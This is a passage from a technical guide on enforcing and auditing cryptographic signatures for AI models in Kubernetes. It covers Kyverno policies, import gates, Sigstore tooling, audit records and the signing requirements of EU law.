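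Kyverno is a widely used admission controller for Kubernetes. In the syntax of Kyverno's *ImageValidatingPolicy*, the policy looks like this:

```
apiVersion: policies.kyverno.io/v1
kind: ImageValidatingPolicy
metadata:
  name: approved-models
spec:
  failurePolicy: Fail
  validationActions: [Deny]
  matchConstraints:
    namespaceSelector:
      matchLabels: { kubernetes.io/metadata.name: models }
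    resourceRules:
      - resources: [pods]
        operations: [CREATE, UPDATE]
        apiGroups: ['']
        apiVersions: [v1]
  matchImageReferences:
    - glob: '*'
  attestors:
    - name: gate
      cosign:
        keyless:
          identities:
            - issuer: https://token.actions.githubusercontent.com
              subject: https://github.com/example-co/import/.github/workflows/approve.yaml@refs/heads/main
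  attestations:
    - name: bom
      intoto: { type: https://cyclonedx.org/bom }
    - name: record
      intoto: { type: https://example-co.example/import/v1 }
  validations:
    - message: mount a model from registry.example by digest
      expression: >-
        size(images.volumes) > 0 && images.volumes.all(v,
          v.startsWith('registry.example/') && v.contains('@sha256:'))
    - message: the import workflow must sign the model
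      expression: >-
        images.volumes.all(v, verifyImageSignatures(v, [attestors.gate]) > 0)
    - message: the import workflow must sign the serving image
      expression: >-
        images.containers.all(c, verifyImageSignatures(c, [attestors.gate]) > 0)
    - message: the AI-BOM must list an allowed licence
      expression: >-
        images.volumes.all(v,
          verifyAttestationSignatures(v, attestations.bom, [attestors.gate]) > 0 &&
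          extractPayload(v, attestations.bom).predicate.components.exists(m,
            m.type == 'machine-learning-model' &&
            m.licenses.exists(x, x.license.id in ['Apache-2.0', 'MIT'])))
    - message: the import record must show a verified publisher and safetensors
      expression: >-
        images.volumes.all(v,
          verifyAttestationSignatures(v, attestations.record, [attestors.gate]) > 0 &&
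          extractPayload(v, attestations.record).predicate.publisher_verified == true &&
          extractPayload(v, attestations.record).predicate.weight_format == 'safetensors')
```

The condition `size(images.volumes) > 0` is needed because a rule about "all" mounted models passes when none are mounted. Without it, a pod that downloads its model at start-up would satisfy every model rule. Init containers, which run before the main container, need their own signature rule.

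Here is a weak version of the same policy:

```
  matchImageReferences:
    - glob: 'registry.example/*'
  attestors:
    - name: anyone
      cosign:
        keyless:
          identities:
            - issuerRegExp: '.*'
              subjectRegExp: '.*'
  validations:
    - message: image must have a signature
      expression: >-
        images.containers.all(c, verifyImageSignatures(c, [attestors.anyone]) > 0)
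```

The pattern `.*` matches any text, so this policy accepts a valid signature from anyone. An intruder with a stolen upload credential could push a serving image with an altered chat template and sign it with a personal Google account, and the cluster would accept it. The policy also does not cover mounted models or images from other registries.

A less obvious mistake is to copy a sample pattern, such as one Kyverno uses to illustrate `subjectRegExp`, which would match a workflow in any GitHub repository. Kyverno also has a version of this policy type that namespace owners can manage without administrator rights. Teams can use it to add their own rules, but the people who deploy models shouldn't be able to edit the company's main policy.

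### A signed model refused over its licence

The licence rule follows a test in *AI-BOM at Admission* (Mikhalev, November 2026). Mikhalev built a Kubernetes cluster without internet access and brought in 16 image tags, the admission software and all the signatures as one signed file. The cluster then rejected a model image that had a valid signature from the trusted key, because the model's AI-BOM listed GPL version 3 and the site allowed only Apache 2.0 and MIT.

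The usual policy would have admitted that model because it checks only that the image is referenced by digest from the right registry and that the operator signed it. It would also admit a model that someone signed by mistake or whose licence changed between releases. Mikhalev's extra rules require a signed AI-BOM and read the licence from it. Each rule verifies the signature before reading the AI-BOM, so a model without a signed one gets a clear refusal instead of an error.

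The cluster can only read the licence listed in the AI-BOM. If the import job copied "MIT" from an inaccurate model card, the model would pass. The rule is most useful when a person or program at the company has first compared the card with the licence file.

### Making the decision at import

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a gate that can allow, quarantine or block a model at import. The gate reads two types of signed claims. Training claims cover the data, code, software environment, settings and hardware behind a model. Release claims cover its digest, file formats, any included code, scan and test results, and the permissions it needs to run. For example, if the publisher signs a claim that the model needs no network access, the company importing it can block the model's connections and treat any attempt to connect as suspicious.

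In one example, a team downloads weights and a tokenizer from a public hub. The release is unsigned, and its format allows code to run during loading. The gate scans the files without loading them and quarantines the model. Its record lists the missing claims, the scan findings and possible remedies, such as repackaging the weights in a safe format. A company with a sandbox can also load the model there, and an unexpected program or network connection would change the decision from quarantine to block.

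Quarantine is a sensible default while few publishers sign, since blocking every unsigned model would leave the company with little to use. It also creates work for whoever reviews the cases. Tan and colleagues give no overhead figures, but they plan to measure the delay for each model and stage, the number of models the gate can process in parallel, false alarms on harmless models and how often staff make exceptions. They acknowledge that the gate can't reliably detect a subtle backdoor in the weights.

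Measurements from another system suggest that the signature checks in an import gate would take little time compared with hashing 16 GB, scanning and human review. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) tested a gateway that passes requests to a commercial model from inside protected hardware. Verifying the hardware's signed statement, done once per session, took less than 5 milliseconds in 95% of cases.

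### One signed verdict in place of many checks

Once the import job has finished its checks, the cluster doesn't need to repeat them. The Kubernetes project adopted this approach for its own container images in October 2026. It has signed them since version 1.24, but according to Kubernetes' *One Signed Answer* (2026), that signature shows only that an image went through the official promotion process, not how or from what source it was built.

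Projects can attach build provenance, but few users check it. To check it, they would have to know each project's signing identity, builder and source repository. A company that runs images from 20 projects would have to keep 60 facts up to date. With a verification summary, users check one signed verdict from a verifier they trust.

The format comes from SLSA. For the example model, a summary from the company's import job could be:

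```
"subject": [ { "name": "example-8b", "digest": { "sha256": "a1f0…" } } ],
"predicateType": "https://slsa.dev/verification_summary/v1",
"predicate": {
  "verifier": { "id": "https://example-co.example/import" },
  "timeVerified": "2026-12-04T09:00:00Z",
  "resourceUri": "registry.example/example-8b",
  "policy": { "digest": { "sha256": "77ab…" } },
  "verificationResult": "PASSED",
  "verifiedLevels": [ "EXAMPLE_CO_MODEL_APPROVED" ]
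}
```

The cluster has to check that the expected verifier signed the summary and that the digest, location and result are correct. A summary with the result `FAILED` can also have a valid signature, so a policy that checks only the signature would accept it.

With a summary, the rules are applied at import instead of admission, so changes to them take longer to take effect. If the company decides in January to stop accepting a licence, models approved in December still have a valid `PASSED` verdict. SLSA now recommends including the policy's digest in the summary, so the cluster could refuse verdicts reached under an old policy. Someone who takes over the import job can approve anything, but they could also do so under the longer policy above, because it relies on that job for every signature.

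### Checking the files on a disk

Kyverno can check a model only if the model is in a registry. Many companies keep weights on a shared disk instead. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* presents a program for this case, the model validation operator:

1. Staff store the model and its OMS signature on a disk that the cluster can mount.
2. They create a `ModelValidation` resource with the two paths and the expected signer and identity provider.
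3. They put a label on each pod that uses the model.
4. When someone creates a labelled pod, the operator adds an init container to it.
5. The init container runs `model_signing`. If the check fails, the pod doesn't start.

Because the hashing happens after admission, the 30-second limit doesn't apply. But Sigstore's conclusion that only verified models run is too strong, because the operator ignores pods without the label, and adding the label to a running pod has no effect until somebody recreates it. The company needs a separate admission policy that refuses unlabelled pods. DevConf.CZ's *No Unsigned Models in My Cluster* (2026), a conference talk abstract, describes pairing the operator with Kyverno to block unsigned models.

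Model files can also change between verification and loading. Sigstore's sample pod mounts the disk without making it read-only, so the application could change the weights after the check. If the application crashes, Kubernetes normally restarts its container without rerunning the init container, so the application reloads the files unchecked. A safer setup copies the model to a private folder, checks it there and gives the application read-only access.

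Sigstore announced the operator as alpha software, with a limit of one `ModelValidation` resource per namespace. Sigstore's plans included checking models in registries without downloading them in full, and rejecting models at admission if they fail verification.

By late 2026 the tools for signing models were ahead of those for enforcing the signatures. Red Hat's *RHSA-2026:50904* (2026) declared its command-line tool for model signing generally available on 5 August. *RHSA-2026:50911* (2026), issued the same day, still lists the operator for enforcing signatures as Technology Preview. Red Hat's *Technology previews* says that such features have no production support, may be incomplete and aren't recommended for production. Enforcement is further along for container images. Red Hat's *Introduction* to the same product line lists Sigstore's Policy Controller, an admission controller for images,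 as generally available.

A company that needs production support today should therefore package its models as registry artifacts and check them the way it checks container images. It can add `model_signing` to its own start-up script if it also wants to check the files before loading them.

### Releasing weights only to an approved runtime

Encryption is harder to bypass than an admission policy, because an administrator can switch off the policy, but a server without the key can't read the encrypted weights. Encryption is useful to a publisher that wants to run a confidential model on a customer's machines. It makes no sense for the example release, which anyone can download.

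Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* describes an open format for this, the Weight Custody Manifest. The manifest identifies the weights and lists the approved measurements, which are digests of serving software in a known state. The model's builder and a custodian, who runs the service that releases keys, both sign it. The release works as follows:

1. The serving software starts in protected hardware and asks the custodian's key broker for the key.
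2. The broker sends a random challenge that it will accept only once.
3. The hardware signs a statement that contains the challenge, the measurement of the running software and a temporary public key.
4. The broker checks the statement against the manifest and against its list of revoked approvals. If the policy requires a graphics processor, the broker checks evidence from that too.
5. It encrypts the model key with the temporary public key, so that nobody who forwards the message can read it.

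The broker must already have a record of which manifest to accept. Otherwise, a customer could write a more permissive manifest, sign it and send it with the request.

In a small test, the broker released a placeholder key to software with the approved measurement and withheld it when one measurement changed. The reference software also passed 91 conformance checks. These results don't show that the weights would stay secret in practice, because the test used invented hardware statements and loaded no model, and the conformance checks didn't cover cryptographic evidence from graphics processors. The Agentic AI Foundation acknowledges these limits. The specification hasn't reached version 1.0.

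An approved measurement doesn't make the software safe. If the approved server has a function that exports the weights, it can still export them. Requiring approval also slows security updates, because every update changes the measurement and the publisher has to approve the new one before the customer can install it.

### Logging, warning and blocking

Switching on the policy in blocking mode on the first day would probably stop something important. *Image signing and provenance*, a practical guide, recommends starting with logging in a development environment, expanding one namespace at a time and blocking only when every deployed image has a signature. For the example company, the order could be:

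1. **List what is running.** Google Cloud offers a tool called k8s-aibom that builds an inventory from the live cluster instead of from build files. It can find models that nobody registered, and running it again later shows what has changed.
2. **Log.** With `validationActions: [Audit]`, Kyverno records each violation and lets the pod start. Early failures will often come from the setup. For example, Kyverno doesn't automatically use a pod's own registry credentials, so somebody has to list them in the policy.
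3. **Warn.** With `[Warn]`, the person deploying the pod sees the message. Automated deployments may hide it, so the security team should also contact the owners of failing pods.
4. **Block.** After two weeks without an unexplained violation, the company switches one namespace to `[Deny]`, then the next.

By default, a Kyverno policy that only logs violations can still block pods, because `failurePolicy: Fail` makes Kubernetes refuse them whenever it can't reach Kyverno. One of Kyverno's own examples combines `failurePolicy: Fail` with logging only. The company should set `failurePolicy` to `Ignore` during the policy's first two stages, logging and warning.

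Blocking affects only new pods. Those already running continue until something restarts them, so a server with a missing signature could run for months and then fail to come back after a hardware fault at night. The company should restart each service during working hours, soon after blocking begins.

As with the verifier, the company should test the policy on cases that ought to fail. Mikhalev runs seven after every change and once a day: one that the cluster has to admit and six that it has to refuse, each for the right reason. The reason matters because a mistyped image name also stops a pod, without testing the policy. Tests for the example policy could include:

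| Test pod | Rule that should refuse it |
|---|---|
| Model without a signature | Model signature |
| Model signed by another of the company's workflows | Model signature |
| Approved model, mounted by tag | Registry and digest |
| No mounted model, with a download at start-up | Registry and digest |
| Unsigned serving image from another registry | Serving image signature |
| Signed model without an AI-BOM | Licence |
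| Signed model under GPL version 3 | Licence |
| Signed model with pickle weights | Import record |

A correct pod has to start in the same run.

### Outages and emergency exceptions

DevToCash's *Cosign Keyless Signing in GitHub Actions* (2026) warns about two problems that many guides leave out: a verifier that can't reach the registry, and a registry clean-up rule that silently deletes signatures. The table lists other failures the company should expect when it blocks unverified pods.

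| Failure | Effect | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Kyverno is down | No new pods start in the namespaces it covers | Run several copies on different machines, and exempt Kyverno itself |
| The registry is down | Kyverno may refuse images that are already on the server | Keep a second registry with the images and their referrers |
| A clean-up rule deletes signatures | Pods keep running but can't restart | Exempt signatures from the rule, and verify every deployed digest daily |
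| Sigstore is down | The import job can't sign new approvals | Keep the list of trusted keys in the cluster, so that old approvals still verify |
| The key broker is down | A server under a Weight Custody Manifest must stop once its authorization lapses | Agree on a renewal period longer than a likely outage |

Setting `failurePolicy: Ignore` permanently would avoid the first problem, but it would also let anyone who can overload Kyverno get an unsigned model into the cluster. It is better to accept that new pods may wait and to keep enough spare servers running to cover the delay.

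When a service is down and its new model fails verification, staff should first roll back to the last approved digest, which needs no exception. If that doesn't help, Kyverno's `PolicyException` can exempt a particular workload without changing the policy for others. The company should decide beforehand who may create an exception, require a second person to approve it, and limit it to one workload. It should also delete the exception within a day, because one left in place continues to exempt the workload after the emergency, and few people remember it's there.

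If a signed model turns out to be dangerous, its signature stays valid, so the company needs a rule that blocks the model by its digest. The company also has to stop the pods that are already running the model, since an admission controller won't.

### How much is signed and checked now

NVIDIA signs all the models it publishes in NGC, and Red Hat lets customers verify its Granite models the same way they verify its software. Kaggle's status is less clear, because OpenSSF describes model signing there both as integrated and as an experimental prototype. The second description is more specific, so it is safer to rely on.

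The available figure for Hugging Face, less than 2%, comes from studies in 2023 and 2024 and covers the hub's older signing option, not OMS. A speaker at DevConf.CZ in June 2026 claimed that people almost never sign and verify AI models. This is consistent with the older figure, but it is the speaker's judgement rather than a measurement.

Package registries have better numbers. PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, reports that 17% of uploads in 2025 included an attestation (PyPI, 2025). That would be roughly 660,000 of the more than 3.9 million new files that year. More than 20% of uploads came through trusted publishing, in which a build job uploads with a short-lived login instead of a stored password.

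The two PyPI figures are close because, as Nesbitt explains, the standard GitHub upload tool creates attestations by default for projects that use trusted publishing. npm has done the same since July 2025. RubyGems says its older certificate scheme, which authors have to set up themselves, is rarely used. A study of 1,523 GitHub issues about SLSA, cited by Nesbitt, found that the main obstacles to adopting it were complex implementation and unclear communication. These findings support signing during upload, as in the Kaggle prototype.

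An upload can carry an attestation that nobody checks. The closest figure for checking is Docker's 0.05% for its retiring signing system, which is weak evidence about newer tools. There appears to be no published count of how many model downloads are verified, how many NGC customers check NVIDIA's signatures or how many clusters refuse unsigned models.

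## What signed records let an auditor establish

An auditor usually arrives months after a model has run and has to rely on the company's records. Supporters of signing say it makes audits faster and their results more reliable. Most of these supporters write or sell signing tools, and few offer measurements.

### What supporters claim

CoSAI makes the broadest claims. Its paper argues that auditors can use the signed claims to trace a model's bias back to the dataset or training step at fault. CoSAI also expects faster incident response and more accountability, because customers could see which publishers release reliable models. In its announcement of the paper, CoSAI (2025) says that automated checks eliminate manual security reviews. That contradicts the paper, which tells publishers to combine signing with rigorous testing and validation. The announcement also lists compliance reporting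 as a feature of the highest maturity level, while the paper treats automatic reports for regulators as something still to be developed.

Tool makers promise similar things. Garcia Veytia and Panato Junior (2025), of Carabiner Systems and Chainguard, offered a conference talk on "unforgeable" compliance with OpenSSF's security baseline for open-source projects. Kainan and Hershman (2026), of JFrog, which sells software registries, propose signed records in *Agentic process evidence* that would make AI coding agents accountable.

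| Claimed benefit | Who claims it | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing a fault to its source | CoSAI | The way signed links work, but no worked case |
| Faster incident response | CoSAI | No data from CoSAI; the Ultralytics attack, where missing attestations helped investigators sort the malicious releases, is one real example |
| Accountability | CoSAI, Kainan and Hershman | A signature does name an identity, though possibly a stolen one; Kainan and Hershman don't report their system in operation |
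| Less manual review | CoSAI's announcement | Assertion |
| Automatic compliance reports | CoSAI | A future opportunity, by its own account |
| Better release management | NVIDIA, in CoSAI's paper | NVIDIA's own experience, without figures |
| Unforgeable compliance | Garcia Veytia and Panato Junior | Signatures expose later changes to evidence, but not evidence that was false from the start |

A signed record could help a publisher defend itself, but it could equally help a customer prove that the publisher shipped the flaw. CoSAI's least plausible claim is that signing and lineage records make publishers "immune to claims of negligence or liability".

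### One decision, traced back

Suppose the example company uses the model to handle refund requests. In January, the publisher corrects the test score on the model's card from 84% to 81%. On 3 March, the model rejects a refund request. In September, an auditor asks which model made this decision, who approved it, and what the model's card said on 3 March.

| Part of the question | Record | What the auditor learns |
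|---|---|---|
| Which model? | Application log | A pod called `serve-7` answered at 14:02, using `example-8b` |
| | Cluster's record of the pod | `serve-7` ran serving image `5d0e` and mounted model `a1f0` |
| Who approved it? | Signed verification summary for `a1f0` | The import workflow approved the model on 4 December |
| | The workflow's review history | A named employee approved that run |
| What did the card say? | The card's layer in `a1f0` | The company's copy gave a score of 84% |
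| | The publisher's signed card attestations | A corrected card with 81% had existed since January |

The last part of the question therefore has two correct answers. The company was still using the old card, and the auditor may want to know why nobody noticed the new one.

Two of these steps often fail in practice. Kubernetes discards a pod's description when the pod is deleted, so the company has to export these records while the pod exists. The auditor also needs to connect two digests for the same model, because the company's approval refers to the registry digest `a1f0` and the publisher's card attestations refer to the root digest `35ad`. The import record should contain both. If it doesn't, the auditor has to download the files and recompute the root digest with the publisher's settings.

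The workflow's signature shows that the import job ran, and the review history shows that an employee clicked "approve", but neither shows whether that employee looked at the test results.

### From the output to the loaded model

The records provide the weakest evidence about which model in memory produced a logged output. The log contains a name, `example-8b`, which the company may reuse for every version. If the company was replacing one version with another on the afternoon of 3 March, both were answering requests under that name. An auditor can tell which one answered if the log recorded the pod's name. Even then, the cluster's record shows only which files were available to the pod, and the serving program could have loaded others.

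Kainan and Hershman address a similar gap in software development, where a code change doesn't show which AI session produced it. Their log format has separate fields for the model requested and the model that answered, since a provider may turn a general name into a dated version. Both fields are optional, and the paper's examples contain names rather than digests of weights. They also review TRACE, a draft format that ties an execution to a model identity, a measurement of the running software and a hash of the tool calls, but not to the execution's result.

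They propose a signed statement with the outcome as its subject and a digest for each session log behind it. An outcome can be a code change or a support case with a ticket number, so the format could also cover a refund request. For the example company, a simpler improvement is to have the serving program hash the model files as it loads them, compare them with the approved list and add the digests to every log entry:

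```
{ "request": "R-20771", "time": "2027-03-03T14:02:11Z",
  "pod": "serve-7", "image": "5d0e…", "model": "a1f0…",
  "prompt_digest": "91bc…", "output_digest": "e6a8…" }
```

The auditor then has to rely on the serving program's report of what it loaded, which is reasonable if the company reviewed and signed that program. Protected hardware could provide stronger evidence by signing each answer, but the tests described earlier used only small models. The log entry should also identify any adapter, wrapper and retrieved documents.

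Rerunning the request is a useful check but a poor substitute for the missing record. The same model can give a different answer if the temperature was above zero, and two different models can easily make the same decision about a refund.

Someone could also delete an unfavorable log entry. Signing each entry doesn't prevent that, as Kainan and Hershman acknowledge. The company can number the entries, include the previous entry's digest in each one and regularly send the newest digest to someone outside the team. An auditor can then see a break where an entry is missing.

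### Cards, containers and components compared

| | Question answered | Question left open | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed card | What did the publisher claim about this model, and when? | Was the claim true, and did anyone at the company read it? | Sign each correction and keep every version |
| Signed container | Which software and packed files did the company approve? | What did the container download later, and did it produce this output? | Sign each build and copy its signatures between registries |
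| Component checks | Which exact tokenizer, template or adapter did a release contain, and where else is it? | Was the file safe, and who approved the combination? | Keep a searchable list of digests and hash the files at loading |

For the refund decision, the auditor needed the card and the container records. Component checks become more useful when somebody finds a bad file.

Suppose a researcher reports in June that the tokenizer in a medical fine-tune of the example release has an altered entry. The company runs 60 models, one of which is that fine-tune. With only one digest per container, it could find other copies of the same container but not other models with the same tokenizer. With a digest for each file, it can search in three steps:

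1. It looks up the bad tokenizer's digest in its inventory and finds four models that contain it, three of them under other names.
2. It compares the remaining tokenizers with the digests that the original publishers signed. Forty-one match, so nobody altered those files after the publishers signed them.
3. It opens the other 15 and looks for the altered entry. Some are inside GGUF files, where the tokenizer has no digest of its own, and others come from publishers who don't sign.

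The company has to inspect 15 tokenizers instead of 60. It can then use the cluster's records to find when the affected models ran, and the application logs to find the decisions they made. The third step is necessary because a tokenizer can contain the altered entry even if its digest doesn't match the bad one. For example, saving the file again with different spacing changes the digest but keeps the entry.

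All of this depends on keeping the digests somewhere people will search. Bisi (2026), in *You Built and Signed Your SBOM. Now What?*, writes that in his experience most software inventory programs fail at this point, after the team has generated and signed everything correctly. He recommends keeping two copies, one attached to the artifact for checks at deployment and one in a searchable inventory. For the tokenizer search, that inventory has to list each model's files, not just its name and version.

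### Checking a ten-minute certificate after ten years

The import job signed its approval on 4 December 2026 with a ten-minute certificate. An auditor can still check the signature in 2036 if the company has kept trustworthy evidence of when the job signed.

The time recorded by Sigstore's original log, Rekor v1, is weak evidence of when something was signed. According to Sigstore's *Timestamps*, the time comes from the log's own clock and isn't part of the append-only data, so someone could change it without being detected. A timestamp authority provides better evidence by signing the time together with the signature, and anyone can run one. Rekor v2 depends on these authorities, but Sigstore has decided to keep v1 as the public default for the foreseeable future. The company should therefore open one of its signature files and check that it contains a signed timestamp.

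A signer shouldn't count on finding its records in the public log later. According to Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA*, the new log stores no attestations and has no search index. Sigstore will periodically replace the log and freeze the old one. Sigstore advises users to save the log's proof beside the artifact when they sign.

| What to keep | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| The model files and every version of the card | A digest can confirm a file but can't recreate it |
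| The signature bundle | It holds the signed statement, signature and certificate |
| The log proof and signed timestamp | They show that the signature existed before the certificate expired |
| The trusted root file from that time | It holds the public keys of the certificate authority, log and timestamp authority |
| The policy | It shows which signers and licences the company accepted then |
| The verification result, with the verifier's version | It shows what the company concluded and which bugs might have misled it |

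The verifier's version matters because verifiers have had serious bugs. GitLab's *Sigstore Java has a vulnerability with bundle verification of integratedTime* describes a release that failed to compare the log's time with the certificate's validity period. A company that kept only the word "passed" couldn't tell whether a corrected verifier would give the same result. A copy of the verifier is also worth keeping, since Sigstore expects the move to post-quantum signatures to break existing client software.

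OpenSSF's *Post Quantum Cryptography in Sigstore* (2026) notes that software signatures must stay verifiable for years or decades. Google has set itself a 2029 deadline for moving to post-quantum cryptography, according to Transparency.dev, and the NIST draft would disallow today's signature schemes by 2035, before the ten years are up. Once somebody can forge signatures made with those schemes, a bundle that appears to date from 2026 might have been forged in 2034, including its timestamp.

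The company can prepare by giving its auditor a list of digests of all its evidence each year. If the 2026 bundle is on a list that the auditor has held since 2026, nobody forged it later. This check relies on the hash function, which quantum computers threaten much less than they threaten signatures. Once a timestamp authority offers ML-DSA signatures, the company could also have it sign the list. Applicable law determines how long the company must keep the evidence.

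### What to ask at each maturity level

CoSAI describes three levels of maturity for model signing but sets no test for reaching any of them. An auditor could ask for the following:

| Level | What the company records | What an auditor would ask to see |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic artifact integrity | A signature over each model's files | The signature check on a model the auditor picks, how the company learned the publisher's identity, and a failed check on an altered copy |
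| 2. Signature chaining and lineage | Signed links from each model to its original and its dependencies | The path from one quantized model back to its original, and a list of models whose chain breaks |
| 3. Structured attestations and policy integration | Signed claims about training, test results and compliance, which software compares with a policy | The policy in force on a past date, the models it refused, every exception, and the evidence behind one claim |

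The auditor should choose which models to examine, because the company will present one with complete records. Few companies will be at a single level, because some of their partners will sign only the files. An auditor would want to know who approved those partners' models and what tests replaced the missing records.

Even a company that produces level 3 attestations for every model may have a cluster that only logs violations and blocks nothing.

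### A passed check and an effective control

A control is a safeguard that a company commits to, such as running only models that its import workflow signed. Software can test part of a control every night, but a person has to judge whether the control works. OpenSSF's Gemara project separates these two tasks. *Introducing the Gemara Model* (Knight, Braswell and Power, 2026) describes it as a shared seven-layer structure for compliance work. The lower layers define the rules and the activities they govern, and the top three cover evaluation, enforcement and audit.

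Each of the top layers has its own record. In a design note, jpower432 and eddie-knight describe an evaluation log as a tool's opinion on whether a control passes, and an audit log as an auditor's opinion on whether it is effective. An enforcement log records what happened after a failed check, including any exceptions and the reasons for them.

For the example company, the evaluation log might show that the cluster refused all eight bad test pods last night and started the good one. The auditor might then find that the tests cover only the `models` namespace, while another team runs two unsigned models elsewhere. The auditor can then conclude that the control doesn't work, even though the tool's result is correct.

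The design note also lets an entry list the evidence the tool examined, which the earlier format didn't record. Each piece of evidence can be listed with its type, collection time, address and digest. The digest is useful when the content at an address can change, as on a web page, but redundant for a container whose address already includes its digest. The evidence field is optional, so a log can be valid without any evidence. OpenSSF's *AuditLog* also makes the evidence field optional in the auditor's format. OpenSSF marks the evaluation format as stable and the other two as experimental.

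The amount of evidence an auditor needs depends on the stakes. Writing for OpenSSF (2026), Eddie Knight compares saying that he is married, which is enough for a trivial question, with showing a certificate that somebody can look up. By the same reasoning, a signed "passed" result may be enough for a model that sorts internal email, but the auditor of a model that rejects refunds should open the evidence and repeat some of the checks. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, also tells auditors of model providers to apply professional judgement and adapt its procedures as the technology and the rules change.

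## What laws and standards ask for

Neither the EU's AI Act nor its Cyber Resilience Act requires publishers to cryptographically sign a model's files, though the AI Act does require people to sign some documents. The clearest requests for digests are in three voluntary texts: ETSI's European standard EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025); the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025); and NIST's guidance SP 800-218A (July 2024).

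The table sorts the main provisions and gives their status in December 2026.

| Relation to signing | Provision | Whom it binds | Date or status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requires a signature or digest | AI Act, Annex IV(2)(g): signed test reports | Providers of high-risk systems | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| | AI Act, Article 47: signed declaration of conformity | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 August 2026, with no practical effect before December 2027 |
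| | EN 304 223, provision 5.2.4-1.2, and UK code, 8.1.2: hashes of model components | Developers who adopt them | Voluntary |
| | SP 800-218A, practice PS.2.1: hashes or signatures | Developers who adopt it | Voluntary |
| Requires an outcome that signing can help show | AI Act, Articles 12, 15, 18 and 19: logs, cybersecurity and records | Providers of high-risk systems | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
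| | AI Act, Article 53: model documentation | Providers of general-purpose models | Since 2 August 2025 |
| | Cyber Resilience Act, Annex I: integrity, component lists and secure updates | Manufacturers of digital products | From 11 December 2027 |
| Has no bearing on signing a model | AI Act, Article 4: staff knowledge of AI | Providers and deployers | Since 2 February 2025 |
| | AI Act, Article 14: human oversight | Providers of high-risk systems | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
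| | AI Act, Article 50(2): marking AI-generated content | Providers of generative systems | Since 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for older systems |

### Whom the AI Act binds, and from when

Most of the AI Act's documentation and security duties fall on providers of high-risk systems. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and offers it or puts it into use under its own name. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as scoring people's creditworthiness, and Annex I covers AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The example company's refund assistant is probably not high-risk. But if the company also built a loan-scoring system on the example release and sold it to a bank, the company would be the provider of a high-risk system, and the bank would be its deployer, the organization that uses it.

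In July 2026 the EU postponed these duties. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for Annex I products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Its stated reasons include delays to technical standards and national supervision.

A system on the market before its deadline is exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If the company starts selling the loan scorer in June 2027, a timestamped signature on that version would help it show later what it was selling before the deadline. Comparing digests would also reveal every later change, but not whether a change was significant.

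### Ten years of documents, six months of logs

The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists what a provider's technical documentation must contain. Item 2(g) asks for test logs and for test reports "dated and signed by the responsible persons". Signed records could supply several other entries too:

- **Versions (item 1(a)):** the root digest of each release and of the one before it.
- **Models from other companies (item 2(a)):** the publisher's signature on the original, and a derivation record showing what the company changed.
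- **Training data (item 2(d)):** the digest of each dataset, alongside a description of where it came from.
- **Changes over the system's life (item 6):** a dated series of signed manifests.

Signing can't provide the explanation that much of the rest needs, such as the reasons for design choices, the arrangements for human oversight and why the chosen accuracy measures suit the system. The 2026 amendments let small and mid-sized companies instead fill in a simplified form, which assessors must accept.

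The European Commission's *Article 47* requires the provider to sign a machine-readable declaration that the system conforms to the Act, either on paper or electronically, and keep it for ten years. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex V* also requires the declaration to include an unambiguous reference for identifying and tracing the system. A digest works well as this reference, but the model's root digest doesn't cover the loan scorer's serving image or wrapper. The company should list the digests of all three components and cite the digest of that list.

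The amendments did not change the date Article 47 starts to apply, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 47* still lists as 2 August 2026. In practice, no provider needs a declaration yet, because the amendments postponed Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk.

Article 18 requires providers to keep the other documents for ten years after the system goes on the market, also. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18 Documentation Keeping*, a law firm's copy of the text, lists the technical documentation, the quality management documentation, any approvals and decisions from outside assessors, and the declaration. The duty starts on the same postponed dates, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 18*. An auditor needs the model files to check a digest, but the list doesn't include them, so a provider could delete the weights and still comply with Article 18.

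Logs have a much shorter minimum retention period. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically, and Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. Suppose the loan scorer goes on sale in January 2028 and refuses an application on 3 March. The bank could delete the log entry in September, unless banking law requires it to keep the entry longer. The company has to keep its documentation until January 2038. An auditor in 2030 could then learn how the company tested the model, but not which version refused the loan.

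The 2026 amendments give some companies another reason to keep logs longer. The AI Office, the European Commission's AI supervisor, has five years to penalize an infringement. It can also order companies under its direct supervision to retain data and documents, but such an order can't recover logs they have already deleted.

### Whether a build job can sign for a person

A build job can run a test, write the report and sign it before anyone has read it. The AI Act doesn't define "signed", so it doesn't directly settle whether such a signature satisfies Annex IV. Under Article 3 of the EU's law on electronic signatures, Regulation 910/2014 (eIDAS), only a natural person can be a signatory. A company can make an electronic seal instead, which shows where data came from and that nobody has changed it.

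| | Who makes it | Legal effect under eIDAS |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic signature | A person | A court can't reject it merely for being electronic (Article 25(1)) |
| Qualified electronic signature | A person, with an approved device and a certificate from an approved provider | The same effect as a handwritten signature (Article 25(2)) |
| Qualified electronic seal | A company, with similar approvals | Courts presume that the data is intact and came from the company (Article 35(2)) |
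| Qualified timestamp | An approved timestamp provider | Courts presume that the date and time are accurate (Article 41(2)) |

The workflow that signs the example company's approvals is not a natural person, so its signature is unlikely to count as a responsible person's. The signature is closer to a seal, and the recitals of eIDAS give software code as an example of something a company can seal. If an employee signs a test report through Sigstore with their own login, that signature is more likely to count as a responsible person's. But it wouldn't have the same standing as a handwritten one, because Sigstore is not an EU-approved trust service.

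The safest arrangement for the loan scorer uses both kinds of signature:

1. The test program writes a report containing the results and the digests of the model, test set and program. The build job signs it.
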